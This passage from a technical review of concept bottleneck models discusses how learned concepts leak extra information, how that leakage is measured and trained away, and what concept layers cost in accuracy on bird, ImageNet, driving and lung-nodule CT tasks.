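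They also trained a linear probe to predict the human concepts from all the learned ones together. On CUB, the probe's error was 0.053 for the modified SENN, compared with 0.031 for the CBM's own concept predictions. This is weak evidence that the individual concepts are meaningful, because enough random concepts would also preserve the network's features, and a probe could recover "yellow belly" from them too. The probe can show that the layer as a whole contains the information, but not that any one concept represents it. Running the same probe on an equal number of random concepts would show how much of its success is due to the learned concepts.

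Saliency maps need no names or labels, and they can show that several concepts depend on the same pixels or that one concept covers unrelated objects. Patches can also work without names. For example, a researcher could cover each car, sign and pedestrian in a street scene in turn and record which of them changes the concept's activation. That would identify the object the concept depends on, but not which of the object's properties matters.

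To find the property, people have to propose a name, as the online workers did for BotCL, and then test it on new images. Those images should include some in which the concept is weak or inactive. If people saw only yellow-bellied birds, the name "yellow belly" would also fit a concept that responds to all birds. Once people have labelled the images, the concept has true values, and the definition of faithfulness applies to it as to any named concept.

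## Whether extra information in the concepts does harm

A concept can correctly predict the property it is named for in every image and still carry other information. Researchers call this leakage. It is possible because most concept values are numbers between 0 and 1 rather than yes-or-no answers, and small differences between the numbers can encode the extra information.

Suppose a driving network has the concept "wet road" and chooses between "stop" and "go". Half the frames call for each action, half show a wet road, and wetness has no connection with the right action. The encoder produces these values:

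| | Right action: stop | Right action: go |
|---|---|---|
| Wet road | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Dry road | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A driving model could set its "wet road" concept to 0.9 or 0.1 when the car should stop, and to 0.8 or 0.2 when it should go. If values above 0.5 count as wet, the concept could be 100% accurate, but its value would also reveal whether the car should stop. A label predictor that outputs "stop" whenever the value is more than 0.35 away from 0.5 would always be right. A passenger who sees "wet road: 0.9" next to "stop" will probably think the car stopped because of the wet road.

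Correct interventions also lower accuracy, from 100% to 50%. If the passenger sets the value to 1 to confirm that the road is wet, or to 0 to confirm that it is dry, the value is always 0.5 away from the middle, so the output is always "stop".

### Measuring leakage

Entropy, H(b), is the uncertainty about b. A label that is "stop" half the time and "go" half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. Mutual information, I(a; b), is how much knowing a reduces the uncertainty about b.

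Moreau and colleagues use two measures built from these quantities. Concept-task leakage compares what the encoder's value cᵢ(x) reveals about the label with what the true concept cᵢ* reveals:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(cᵢ(x); y) − I(cᵢ*; y)] / H(y))

In the example, the encoder's value determines the label, so it gives 1 bit of information about it. The true wetness of the road gives 0 bits. CTL is therefore (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible score.

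Inter-concept leakage makes the same comparison for two concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, [I(cᵢ(x); cⱼ(x)) − I(cᵢ*; cⱼ*)] / √(H(cᵢ(x)) H(cⱼ(x))))

Suppose the network also has the concept "night", which is unrelated to wetness and to the right action, and the encoder stores the right action in its value in the same way. The two concept values then share 1 bit of information, while the true concepts share none. Each value has four equally likely settings, so its entropy is 2 bits, and ICL is 1/√(2 × 2) = 0.5.

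Because these measures are computed on one or two concepts at a time, they can miss information that is encoded in several concepts together. Suppose every animal in a dataset has fur and a tail. The model gives dogs either 0.9 for both concepts or 0.8 for both, and gives cats 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other. If all four combinations are equally common, neither value alone helps to predict the animal or the other value. Both measures are therefore zero, even though the two values together always distinguish cats from dogs.

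*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) has a definition that covers this case. It measures how much information about the label the exact values of all the concepts together add to what their yes-or-no versions provide. For the cats and dogs, this is 1 bit.

A low CTL score can also mean that the model doesn't use its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a CTL of 0.052 for a CBM, 0.098 for a concept embedding model and 0.002 for an energy-based CBM. The energy-based model scored lowest because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts.

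### Why the estimates are fragile

Real concept values vary continuously, so researchers have to estimate mutual information from a limited number of images. Moreau and colleagues place a bell curve around each observed value and add the curves up, once for all images and once for each class. If a value is much more common within an image's own class than overall, it reveals a lot about the class. The estimate is the average of

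log [density of the value within the image's class / density of the value overall]

The estimate depends on the width of the curves, which the paper sets to 1.06 × (standard deviation) × N^(−1/5), where N is the number of images. For "wet road", the standard deviation is 0.35, so 1,000 images give a width of about 0.09, almost the distance between 0.8 and 0.9. The curves for "stop" and "go" therefore overlap, and the estimate is about 0.35 bits instead of 1.

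Another way to measure leakage is to train a classifier to predict the label with and without the extra information. A weak classifier may miss information encoded in the concepts that a better one would find. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) found that the choice of classifier affected how stable their measure was, and that XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most reliable. The numbers of features and concepts also had a large effect. Their main tests used synthetic data, where they controlled the leakage.

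Debole and colleagues measure the extra information in the concepts without estimating mutual information. They rank the concepts by how closely their true values correlate with the label, then add them one at a time, starting with the least relevant. At each step they compare how well the learned and the true values predict the label, and they average the cases in which the learned values do better. This could happen, for example, if a network recorded the name of a basketball team in the concept "young" because the team helps to predict whether the person is male. Scores from these different methods are not interchangeable, so comparisons are safest within a single study.

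### The case against leakage

Leakage also occurs without joint training, which Margeloiu and colleagues had blamed for it. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits and trained an encoder on the remaining images to predict the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". Then they froze the encoder and trained a second network to tell odd digits from even ones using its two outputs. Neither concept is present in any image, so the true concept labels allow only 50% accuracy, but the network reached 69%.

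Leakage occurs because a concept's probability depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", which places all the other digits on a scale. This scale correlated strongly (−0.72) with the main direction in which the images differed, and that direction alone predicted odd or even with 86% accuracy. An encoder that never sees a 4 is an extreme case, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that the amount of leakage depended on the network's design and training. But random concepts leaked too, which fits their ability to preserve a network's features.

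Another of their experiments left out a relevant concept. The label was positive if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the CBM had concepts for only two of the numbers. The true values of these two concepts determine the label when they agree, but leave it at 50/50 when they differ. The best possible score from those values alone is 0.875, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The jointly trained CBM scored 0.999, so its two concepts must have carried information about the missing one.

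Mahinpei and colleagues then added an unnamed unit to the network, hoping it would capture the missing concept. It didn't do so reliably, and the named concepts stayed mixed. Removing correlations between concepts also failed, because two values can be uncorrelated and still carry information about each other.

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that a supervisor of a leaky network can never be sure whether a concept has a high value because it is present or because the value encodes something else. Their remedy is to pass only yes-or-no concepts to the label predictor, which destroys codes like the one in "wet road". They add two things to recover accuracy:

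- The encoder predicts concepts one after another, using the earlier ones, so that it can learn that an animal with scales has no fur.
- A side channel learns further yes-or-no concepts without names, which hold what the named ones leave out.

They can also use the side channel to estimate how complete the named concepts are. The estimate is I(y; c*) / I(y; c*, x), the share of the available information about the label that the named concepts supply. In the experiment with three numbers, the two named concepts supply half a bit of the one bit available, so the score is 0.5. If users need an answer that depends only on named concepts, a small network can predict the unnamed concepts from the named ones, so that nothing else from the image affects the answer.

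Yes-or-no concepts can still leak extra information. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount about digit images. An encoder can also leak information through its errors, for example by marking "fur" as absent only for one species.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces the extra information to the training objective. The objective rewards a concept value from which the concept can be predicted, but does not penalize any other information in that value. In the worst case, the part of the network reserved for "red light" could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

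The minimal CBM adds the missing penalty, which pulls the value for a concept towards +3 when the concept is present and −3 when it is absent, whatever else the image shows. Random noise added to the value blurs small remaining differences. If the penalty works fully, only the presence of the concept affects the value.

One test withheld some known properties from the concept list and measured how much the concept layer reduced uncertainty about them, beyond the reduction from the true concepts alone. The task on Shapes3D was to name the object's shape.

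| Network | Shapes3D: withheld information | Shapes3D: accuracy | CUB: withheld information | CUB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| CBM | 18.1% | 100% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Concept embedding model | 15.8% | 100% | 3.9% | 77.5% |
| Minimal CBM, weak penalty | 2.5% | 100% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
| Minimal CBM, medium penalty | 0.2% | 32.2% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
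| Minimal CBM, strong penalty | 0.0% | 30.1% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

The CBM kept as much withheld information about birds as the ordinary network did. On Shapes3D, it even kept information about the camera's orientation, which is useless for the task. These results strongly support the claim that training on concepts doesn't create a bottleneck.

The Shapes3D accuracies also suggest that the measure can miss leakage. The withheld properties were the colours of the floor and wall, and a weak penalty removed nearly all trace of them. Yet the network still named every shape correctly, although the listed concepts contain almost no information about shape, so the shape itself must have leaked. When a stronger penalty stopped this, accuracy fell close to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes.

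Almudévar and colleagues do not regard the lower accuracy as a flaw, because it means the network relies less on information outside its concepts. On ordinary photographs, though, their penalty removed only part of that information. On CIFAR-10, the strongest version reduced it from 18.5% to 17.6%, and accuracy fell from 73.8% to 70.5%.

### Three kinds of harm

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) sorts the objections to leakage into claims about interventions, interpretability and safety.

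The easiest claim to test is that intervening to correct a leaky concept may erase information that the label predictor needs. Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts could increase an ordinary CBM's error on birds and CIFAR-10, whereas corrections helped the minimal CBM. On animal photographs, where all the networks leaked little, corrections helped them about equally. Koh and colleagues' X-ray model that got worse when given true concepts also fits the claim.

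Critics claim that extra information harms interpretability because a person who reads the concept values can't reconstruct how the network reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that critics rarely define interpretability precisely enough to test this. But one could test it by asking people to predict the network's answer from the concepts it displays. For "wet road", they would fail unless they knew the code.

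The safety concern is that leaked information may be a shortcut, such as a background that happens to appear with a species in the training pictures. The network may then fail in new conditions, or use private or unfair information without showing it. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this concern but sets it aside because all neural networks can learn shortcuts. They can, but a concept layer is supposed to help people notice shortcuts, and one hidden inside an innocent-looking concept is harder to notice than one in a network that offers no explanation.

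### Training the leakage away

Moreau and colleagues' f-CBM, from March 2026, turns the measure of concept-task leakage into part of the training objective. For each concept, training estimates how much the encoder's value and the concept label each reveal about the class, and penalises the squared difference:

L_leak = ([Î(cᵢ(x); y) − Î(cᵢ*; y)] / H(y))²

Î is the bell-curve estimate described above. It changes smoothly with the concept values, so training can follow its gradient, which would be impossible if the method sorted values into bins. Because the difference is squared, the penalty also applies when a concept carries too little information. If the concept label supplies 40% of the information about the class and the encoder's value supplies only 10%, the penalty is 0.3² = 0.09.

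The leakage penalty starts at zero and grows during training, so that the encoder can learn the concepts first. Training also rescales this penalty and the concept error to about the size of the label error, so that neither dominates.

f-CBM also replaces the label predictor's single weight for each concept and class with a curve, learned by a one-layer Kolmogorov–Arnold network. The output is still a sum of separate contributions, and a person can inspect each curve. For the class "Sports", for example, a higher value of "athletic performance" helps up to a point and then makes no further difference. If the label predictor were limited to straight lines, the encoder might distort the concept values to compensate.

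Early in training on news articles, the concept "athletic performance" had different typical values for technology, music and food articles, although it shouldn't separate those classes. By the end, the three sets of values nearly coincided. Across the straight-line and curved versions, the penalty reduced average task leakage from 0.279 to 0.075, while accuracy fell only from 98.18% to 97.97%. Inter-concept leakage also fell, though the penalty doesn't target it.

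This small loss of accuracy was measured on an easy task with four classes and 195 concepts. When Moreau and colleagues added the penalty and the curves to an independently trained CBM, accuracy dropped by 2.0% on the news articles and 2.7% on DBpedia. On 15 bird species, f-CBM reached 79.3%, which was lower than a black-box baseline (91.3%) but higher than other concept models.

In simulated interventions on the news articles, f-CBM was the only network that kept improving as the researchers corrected more concepts. An independently trained CBM improved at first and then declined slightly. A third type, trained with a side channel that the researchers later removed, got worse. These results support the strict side's claim about interventions.

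The penalty can miss extra information in two ways. It treats each concept separately, so it could not detect the code in "fur" and "tail". It also measures extra information relative to the concept labels, which in f-CBM are surrogate labels. If the labels themselves encode the class, as in some methods described earlier, the network can copy that information without penalty.

### The case for some leakage

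Espinosa Zarlenga notes that real concept lists are incomplete, like the X-ray list without cysts. A network that uses only the listed concepts will then be inaccurate, and people won't use it. The network therefore needs the missing information, and he asks how it can use that information without making interventions less effective.

Concept embedding models, which Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, introduced, offer one way. The encoder computes two lists of numbers for each concept, cᵢ⁺(x) for when it is present and cᵢ⁻(x) for when it is absent, along with the probability pᵢ that it is present. The label predictor receives the mixture

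pᵢcᵢ⁺(x) + (1 − pᵢ)cᵢ⁻(x)

An intervention sets pᵢ to 1 or 0. If a user confirms "black wings", the label predictor gets the full "present" list. The encoder computed that list from the image, so it can still differ between a crow and a blackbird, and the correction leaves this extra information in place. The model also receives random corrections during training, which teach the label predictor to respond to them.

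A hybrid CBM, such as Sawada and Nakamura's CBM-AUC, carries extra information explicitly by adding unnamed values to the concept layer. Espinosa Zarlenga counts these side channels as leakage too, because they let information outside the named concepts reach the answer.

He calls leakage benign if the concept layer can be divided into a part that interventions change and a residual r(x) that meet two conditions:

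- **Sufficiency:** the residual holds nearly everything about the label that the true concepts leave out, or I(y; r(x) | c*) ≈ I(y; x | c*).
- **Localisation:** what a concept contributes to predicting the label is in the part that an intervention on that concept changes, rather than in the residual.

To encourage this, he adds a term to the usual objective. For a hybrid CBM with label predictor q, it is the average label error when all the named concepts have their true values and the residual stays as the encoder computed it:

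L_int = E[L_y(q(c*, r(x)), y)]

If this term had all the weight, the label predictor would learn only from true concepts, as in independent training. The term doesn't directly require localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn the simplest solution. When training supplies the true value of "black wings", using that value is simpler than encoding the same information again elsewhere.

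He tested this on a version of CUB with only 22 concepts. His hybrid CBM added 500 unnamed values to these, which gave it ample capacity to leak information.

| | Hybrid CBM with L_int | Independent CBM |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Concept score (50 is chance) | 93.65 | 93.90 |

The hybrid was far more accurate, and its concepts were almost as good. After several corrections, it was also more accurate than the independent CBM with all 22 concepts corrected. Without L_int, large hybrids and some other leaky networks hardly responded to corrections, and adding it fixed this. Even an ordinary network became correctable when L_int treated 22 of its units as concepts. These units came to match the concepts with a score of 80.79, although only L_int linked them to the concepts during training.

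This refutes the claim that leakage always ruins interventions. It also confirms that untreated leakage can do so.

The evidence about interpretability is weaker. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights in the two label predictors. On average, 4.31 of the five were the same, close to the 4.45 for two independent CBMs trained from different starting points. Without L_int, the overlap was 2.01. But the hybrid's 500 unnamed values could still have a large combined effect through smaller weights. They must matter a good deal, because they are the main difference between a network that is right 48% of the time and one that is right 73%.

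Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that even a network without leakage can't fully explain its predictions if the concept list is incomplete. This confuses explaining the true species with explaining the network's answer. The 22 concepts can't account for the true species whether or not there is leakage, but in a network without leakage they do account for everything that led to its answer, including its mistakes.

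### When people correct only a few concepts

L_int trains the network for the case where someone has corrected every concept, but a person checking a bird photograph is more likely to correct two or three. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied such partial corrections in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (October 2026).

The harm of correcting a set of concepts S is the average label loss after the corrections minus the average loss before them. A positive harm means that giving the network the true concept values made its label predictions worse on average.

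The residual can do harm when it makes up for a concept's errors. Suppose a network computes how hard to brake by adding the value of "red light" to a residual. The encoder misses red lights partly hidden by a lorry, so "red light" is 0 in those frames, and training has made the residual 1 to compensate. The sum is 1, which is correct. If a passenger then corrects "red light" to 1, the residual stays at 1, so the sum is 2 and the car brakes twice as hard as it should.

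Verghese and colleagues proved that sufficiency and localisation don't rule this out. For any error rate p below one half, they construct a case in which localisation holds exactly and sufficiency falls short by only

−p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

For a concept that is wrong 1% of the time, this is 0.08 bits. Yet correcting the concept can increase the squared error by any amount. The theorem shows that such networks can exist, not that they are common. It agrees with the caveat in Espinosa Zarlenga's own paper that the two conditions can't guarantee that interventions will work, because this also depends on the label predictor.

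The experiments are a more serious challenge to his training method. They tested every combination of corrections and all 120 possible orders on synthetic data with five named concepts. Without special training, 84% of the orders led through a state worse than making no corrections. Full correction also did more harm when the label depended more on concepts missing from the list.

For CUB, they drew up 80 different lists of 50 concepts. With each list they trained three hybrid CBMs: one with the usual objective, one with L_int, and one with L_int plus a new term, L_mono. This term takes a random set of corrections, adds one more, and penalises the network if the label loss goes up:

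L_mono = E[max(0, loss after the extra correction − loss before it)]

Training on L_mono adjusts only the residual and the label predictor, not the encoder's concept predictions. Otherwise, the network could lower the penalty by changing its concept predictions to suit the corrections.

The researchers tested 512 random orders of correction for each network. With the usual objective, correcting all 50 concepts increased the average loss by 0.0198. With L_int, the same corrections decreased it by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders still passed through a harmful state. Adding L_mono reduced that share to 51.4%. The largest increase in loss along the way, averaged over the networks, fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004.

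Accuracy stayed at about 78% with all three methods, but the concepts became somewhat less accurate. Their mean squared error was 0.141 under the usual objective, 0.156 with L_int and 0.146 with both terms.

The 91.2% supports the strict side, since most orders of correction still had a harmful stage after training meant to make leakage benign. But an order counts as harmful even if the loss rises only slightly at a single stage, and with both terms the increases were very small, which supports the other side. A network with a side channel can therefore keep its accuracy and respond to corrections with almost no harm on average, though a correction could still make the answer worse for a single photograph.

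The study also doesn't show that leakage causes all of the harm, because it includes no networks without a residual for comparison. Verghese and colleagues point out that partial corrections can cause trouble even with a complete list of concepts. If a user corrects "black wings" but not the related "black back", the label predictor may receive a combination that never appeared in training.

### What would divide the two sides

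Both sides accept that accurate concepts can leak, that leakage can make interventions backfire, and that an incomplete list of concepts limits the accuracy of a network that uses nothing else. They also recommend similar networks. Havasi and colleagues propose a side channel as a remedy for leakage, and Espinosa Zarlenga defends the same device but calls it a form of leakage. Extra information inside a concept named "wet road" misleads people about that concept, which a separate value labeled as unnamed at least avoids.

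The remaining disagreement is about whether accuracy gained from unexplained information is worth having. To test this, researchers could train two networks on the same incomplete list of concepts. One would use only yes-or-no concepts, and the other would have a side channel and be trained with both L_int and L_mono. People would see the concept values, predict each network's answer and correct the few concepts they thought most important. Some of the test images would break a link that held in training, such as the one between a species and its background.

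If the leaky network stayed more accurate on those images after people's corrections, and people predicted its answers about as well, the strict side would have little reason to object. If its advantage disappeared when the background changed, or if people thought they understood answers that really came from the side channel, the network without leakage would be the better choice despite its lower accuracy. The intervention experiments described here took their corrections from the dataset, so they could not test how people choose corrections or what people conclude from the explanations.

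## What the explanations cost in accuracy

In 2020, Koh and colleagues described their concept bottleneck models (CBMs) as competitive with ordinary networks, because the best CBMs had slightly lower error in grading knee X-rays and slightly higher error in identifying bird species. Later studies report results ranging from accuracy losses of more than ten percentage points to clear gains. Much of this variation comes from the choice of baseline and the limit on explanation length.

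### Choosing the baseline

Measuring the accuracy lost to the concept layer alone requires a baseline with the same backbone but no concept layer. For a frozen backbone, this is usually a linear probe, a single layer of weights that maps the features h(x) directly to the answer. Comparison with a tuned black box, whose backbone is also adapted to the task, shows how much accuracy designers lose by choosing a concept model over an ordinary network. Comparison with the best current model for the task shows how much a hospital or carmaker would lose in practice, but that model may have had more training data or extra inputs.

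*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) tested several backbones on ImageNet100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes. With ResNet-50, the linear probe reached 91.30% accuracy and the best concept model reached 90.12%. With the newer Perception Encoder, they reached 96.56% and 96.14%. The concept layer lowered accuracy in both cases, but comparing the Perception Encoder concept model with the ResNet-50 probe would suggest that it raised accuracy by almost five points.

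The CBM-Suite paper's comparison with earlier methods doesn't separate the effect of the framework from that of the backbone. On the full ImageNet, CBM-Suite reached 81.56% accuracy with the Perception Encoder, while a label-free CBM reached 71.95% with ResNet-50.

### How a network can bypass its concepts

Many CBMs that get their surrogate labels from a vision-language model have a linear concept encoder and a linear label predictor. If W holds the encoder's weights and V the label predictor's, the class scores are

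V c(x) = V W h(x) = M h(x)

where M = VW is a single matrix, so the two layers together can do no more than one. If there are at least as many independent concepts as features, a suitable V can make M equal to any matrix, including the linear probe's, whatever the concepts mean. Tapli and colleagues call this the linearity problem. It is closely related to the earlier finding that random concepts classify well.

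A linear CBM using ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, still reached more than 85% accuracy on ImageNet100 when 2,500 strings of random letters replaced the relevant concepts. It did equally well with words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law.

A linear concept model with a long list of concepts can therefore come close to the accuracy of its linear probe even if the concepts are useless. But the concepts may still be good, since a linear encoder can detect yellow bellies correctly, and the weighted sum is then a real explanation. The equivalence no longer holds if each class may use only a few concepts, because each row of M can then combine only a few rows of W.

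### Remedies and their price

Tapli and colleagues first propose checking whether a concept list suits the images before training anything. A vision-language model scores an image against every concept. The method takes the 100 highest scores, converts them into shares p₁ to p₁₀₀ that add up to 1, and computes their entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The entropy H ranges from 0, when one concept stands out completely, to log 100, or 4.61, when all 100 concepts fit equally well. A relevant list should have low entropy, because only a few of its concepts should fit any one picture. The table gives averages for two vision-language models, SAIL and CLIP. The relevant concepts come from GPT-3 for ImageNet100 and Places365, and are the human attributes for CUB.

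| Concept list | ImageNet100, SAIL | CUB, SAIL | Places365, SAIL | ImageNet100, CLIP | CUB, CLIP | Places365, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 | 4.479 | 4.456 | 4.482 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 | 4.480 | 4.422 | 4.472 |
| Random letters | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 | 4.555 | 4.542 | 4.557 |

SAIL separates the lists well, but with CLIP, Roman law appears slightly more relevant to birds than the birds' own attributes. This contradicts the paper's claim that the measure works for every model it tested. The measure also did poorly at pruning a list of bird attributes in which a quarter of the entries were random words, since only 17.9% of the entries it removed were random.

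The second remedy makes the encoder non-linear by using two layers of weights with a step between them that sets negative values to zero, so the matrices can no longer be combined into one. With this encoder, irrelevant concepts reduced accuracy on ImageNet100 by about 25 points, to roughly 60%. Guessing would give 1%, so the concept values still carry a good deal of information unrelated to their names.

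The non-linear encoder also lowers accuracy with relevant concepts. The third remedy, distillation, is meant to make up for this by training the label predictor on both the correct answers and the scores that the linear probe gives to every class. If the probe rates a picture as 70% wolf and 25% husky, the label predictor learns that the two look alike, which it could not learn from the label "wolf" alone.

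| Network on ImageNet100, with ResNet-50 and SAIL | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe | 91.30% |
| Linear CBM | 87.96% |
| Linear CBM with distillation | 90.37% |
| Non-linear CBM | 82.27% |
| Non-linear CBM with distillation | 85.56% |

Closing the bypass lowered accuracy by 5.7 points, and distillation recovered 3.3 of them. On Places365, distillation raised the non-linear CBM's accuracy from 33.64% to 35.44%, still below the linear probe's 47.33%. Distillation changes only the label predictor, so it cannot add information to the concept values, but it can train the predictor to use any leaked information they already contain. Tapli and colleagues say that distilled models still need to be tested for this.

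The accuracy gap also depended on which vision-language model supplied the surrogate labels. With CLIP or SigLIP instead of SAIL, the non-linear CBM came within about one or two points of the ResNet-50 probe. But CLIP's scores hardly distinguished relevant concepts from unrelated ones about Roman law, so leakage may partly explain a small gap.

### Accuracy when explanations must be short

A network can also recover accuracy by using more concepts than anyone can follow. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 81% of LaBo's answers changed, as did 98% of LM4CV's. LaBo uses thousands of phrases from a language model, while LM4CV uses a shorter list but links every concept to every class.

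They therefore compare methods at the same average number of nonzero weights per class, which they call the number of effective concepts (NEC). To reach a chosen NEC, training starts with a penalty strong enough to leave very few nonzero weights, then relaxes it step by step. If too many weights remain, the smallest are removed. LM4CV has no sparse version, so at an NEC of 5 it has only five concepts in total.

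The next table sets these results beside accuracies without such a limit, which Zhao and colleagues measured with the same backbone, CLIP's ResNet-50.

| Network | ImageNet, no fixed limit | ImageNet, NEC of 5 | CUB, no fixed limit | CUB, NEC of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 72.6% | – | 67.4% | – |
| LaBo | 72.1% | 24.3% | 66.8% | 42.0% |
| LM4CV | 69.6% | 3.8% | 65.6% | 3.6% |
| Label-free CBM | 67.5% | 52.9% | 58.6% | 31.4% |
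| VLG-CBM | 65.7% | 59.7% | 68.0% | 60.4% |
| Random concepts | – | 18.0% | – | 25.4% |

On ImageNet, LaBo is almost as accurate as the linear probe when its explanations can be long, but it loses two-thirds of its accuracy when they must be short. VLG-CBM ranks last of the four concept models with long explanations and first with short ones. Different teams produced the two sets of figures, so small differences between them would mean little, but these differences are large.

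Limiting the NEC to 5 doesn't always expose meaningless concepts. When Srivastava and colleagues used a ResNet-18 already trained on bird species, random concepts reached 68.9% accuracy at that limit, while the label-free CBM reached only 53.5%. The network's features already separate the species so well that a few random mixtures of them are enough to classify most birds correctly. VLG-CBM's 75.8% is 22.3 points above the label-free CBM but only 6.9 points above random concepts.

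Zhao and colleagues' measure, concept-efficient accuracy, penalises the total number of concepts a method uses and gives yet another ranking. On average across 11 datasets, PS-CBM ranked first of nine methods in both accuracy and efficiency. DN-CBM was second in accuracy, with 77.3%, but sixth in efficiency because it used 8,192 concepts. Res-CBM used only 291 and rose from eighth in accuracy to third in efficiency.

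This measure ignores how many concepts affect a single answer. LM4CV came fourth in efficiency even though it needs nearly all its concepts for every class. A network with thousands of concepts but only five per class would score badly, though its explanations would be easier to read. NEC is more useful for someone who has to check individual answers. The total number of concepts matters more to someone who has to review them all in advance.

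### When a concept model beats its linear probe

PS-CBM was more accurate than the linear probe on all 11 of Zhao and colleagues' datasets when both used CLIP's ResNet-50. Its average was 78.3%, and the probe's works out at 76.3%. The concept layer seems to have improved accuracy here.

But a concept layer can't add information to the features it receives. If PS-CBM's encoder is a single linear layer, as the paper's description suggests, then by the linearity argument some linear probe could give exactly the same answers. The gain must then come from training. The concept labels may help because they depend partly on the class, so learning to predict them also trains the network to separate classes. The probe may also not have been fully tuned. With the stronger CLIP ViT-L/14 backbone, the average lead shrank to about half a point.

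Short explanations reduce accuracy much less when the backbone was trained on the task. With CLIP's features, VLG-CBM at an NEC of 5 was 13 points less accurate than the linear probe on ImageNet. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, it reached 73.2%, about three points below the 76.1% that Norrenbrock and colleagues measured for an unrestricted ResNet-50.

VLG-CBM's accuracy gap is small partly because its concept labels also contain information about the class. On birds, it reached 75.8% with its original labels. In the M-CBM study, De Santis and colleagues removed the class information from those labels, and accuracy fell to 69.1% with a similar limit on explanation length. Their black-box baseline reached 76.7%, so the gap grew from about one point to nearly eight.

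### Driving scenes

None of the concept networks described so far, including C-SENN, matched Xu and colleagues' best black box on BDD-OIA, the driving dataset with labelled reasons. Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues (2023) studied a different task in *Driving through the Concept Gridlock*, using video to predict the steering angle and the distance to the car ahead.

The model uses 643 short scene descriptions, some written by GPT-3.5 and some adapted from human annotations. CLIP scores every frame against every description. A Longformer, a transformer designed for long sequences, then makes a prediction from these scores and the car's recent speed, steering angle and distance from the vehicle in front.

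In the black-box versions, the Longformer receives ordinary image features instead of concept scores. GapFormer is a model specialised for keeping a distance from the car ahead. Comma2k19 is mostly motorway driving, and NuScenes is mostly city driving. The figures are average errors, so lower is better.

| Network | Comma2k19: steering | Comma2k19: distance | NuScenes: steering | NuScenes: distance |
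|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP features | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| ResNet features | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
| Vision transformer features | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| 643 concepts | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| 100 of the concepts, chosen at random | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GapFormer | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.74 |

On the motorway, the concepts seem to improve distance predictions and worsen steering predictions. This makes some sense, because a phrase such as "a car in the lane ahead in close proximity" is about distance, while few phrases describe how sharply a road bends. With 100 concepts, the network had lower distance errors than GapFormer on both datasets.

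However, the results vary too much to show whether the explanations raise or lower accuracy. On NuScenes, the distance error was 0.02 with 48 randomly chosen concepts, 0.51 with 100 and 4.21 with all 643. The researchers tested on only a tenth of their 250 NuScenes scenes, so a few unusual scenes could change the result. CLIP computes the concept scores from its own image features, so the features contain at least as much information about distance as the scores do. The much larger motorway error with CLIP features probably means that the Longformer learned poorly from them. Every version also receives recent distances and steering angles, so it can predict a good deal without the camera.

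The concepts were often wrong as well. Echterhoff and colleagues showed crowdworkers short clips, each with its three most frequent concepts. Individual workers judged all three correct in 23% of cases for NuScenes and 19% for Comma2k19. Even correct concepts explain only part of the prediction, because the Longformer that combines them over time is a black box.

### Medical images

A medical model may also do well only on images from the hospitals that supplied its training data. Tushar, Adamo and Rubin (2026), in *Distilling CT Foundation Models into Editable Concept Bottlenecks*, tested for this with lung nodules, small growths visible on CT scans. They started with two large frozen networks trained on CT scans, CT-FM and FMCIB. For each, they trained linear concept encoders on 2,610 nodules that radiologists had rated for eight properties, such as a spiky edge. A label predictor then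 estimated cancer risk from the eight concepts and the nodule's size.

The label predictor was trained on 5,302 nodules from a US screening trial and tested externally on 2,487 nodules from Duke University, 264 of them malignant. Performance was measured by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random malignant nodule above a random benign one.

On the external data, the concept models scored 0.72 with CT-FM and 0.73 with FMCIB, while linear probes on the same features scored 0.60 and 0.67. However, the probes did not receive the nodule's size, which alone scored 0.73. On the internal test, size alone and both concept models all scored 0.86. The concepts did not measurably improve the ranking over size alone, and Tushar and colleagues conclude that size accounted for most of the models' performance. They leave testing a probe that also receives size to future work.

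The concepts also matched radiologists' ratings poorly. On nodules left out of training, the best concept accounted for 24% of the variation in the ratings, and three of the eight accounted for almost none. On the training nodules, FMCIB's encoders seemed to account for 98%, so checking concepts on training data can be very misleading.

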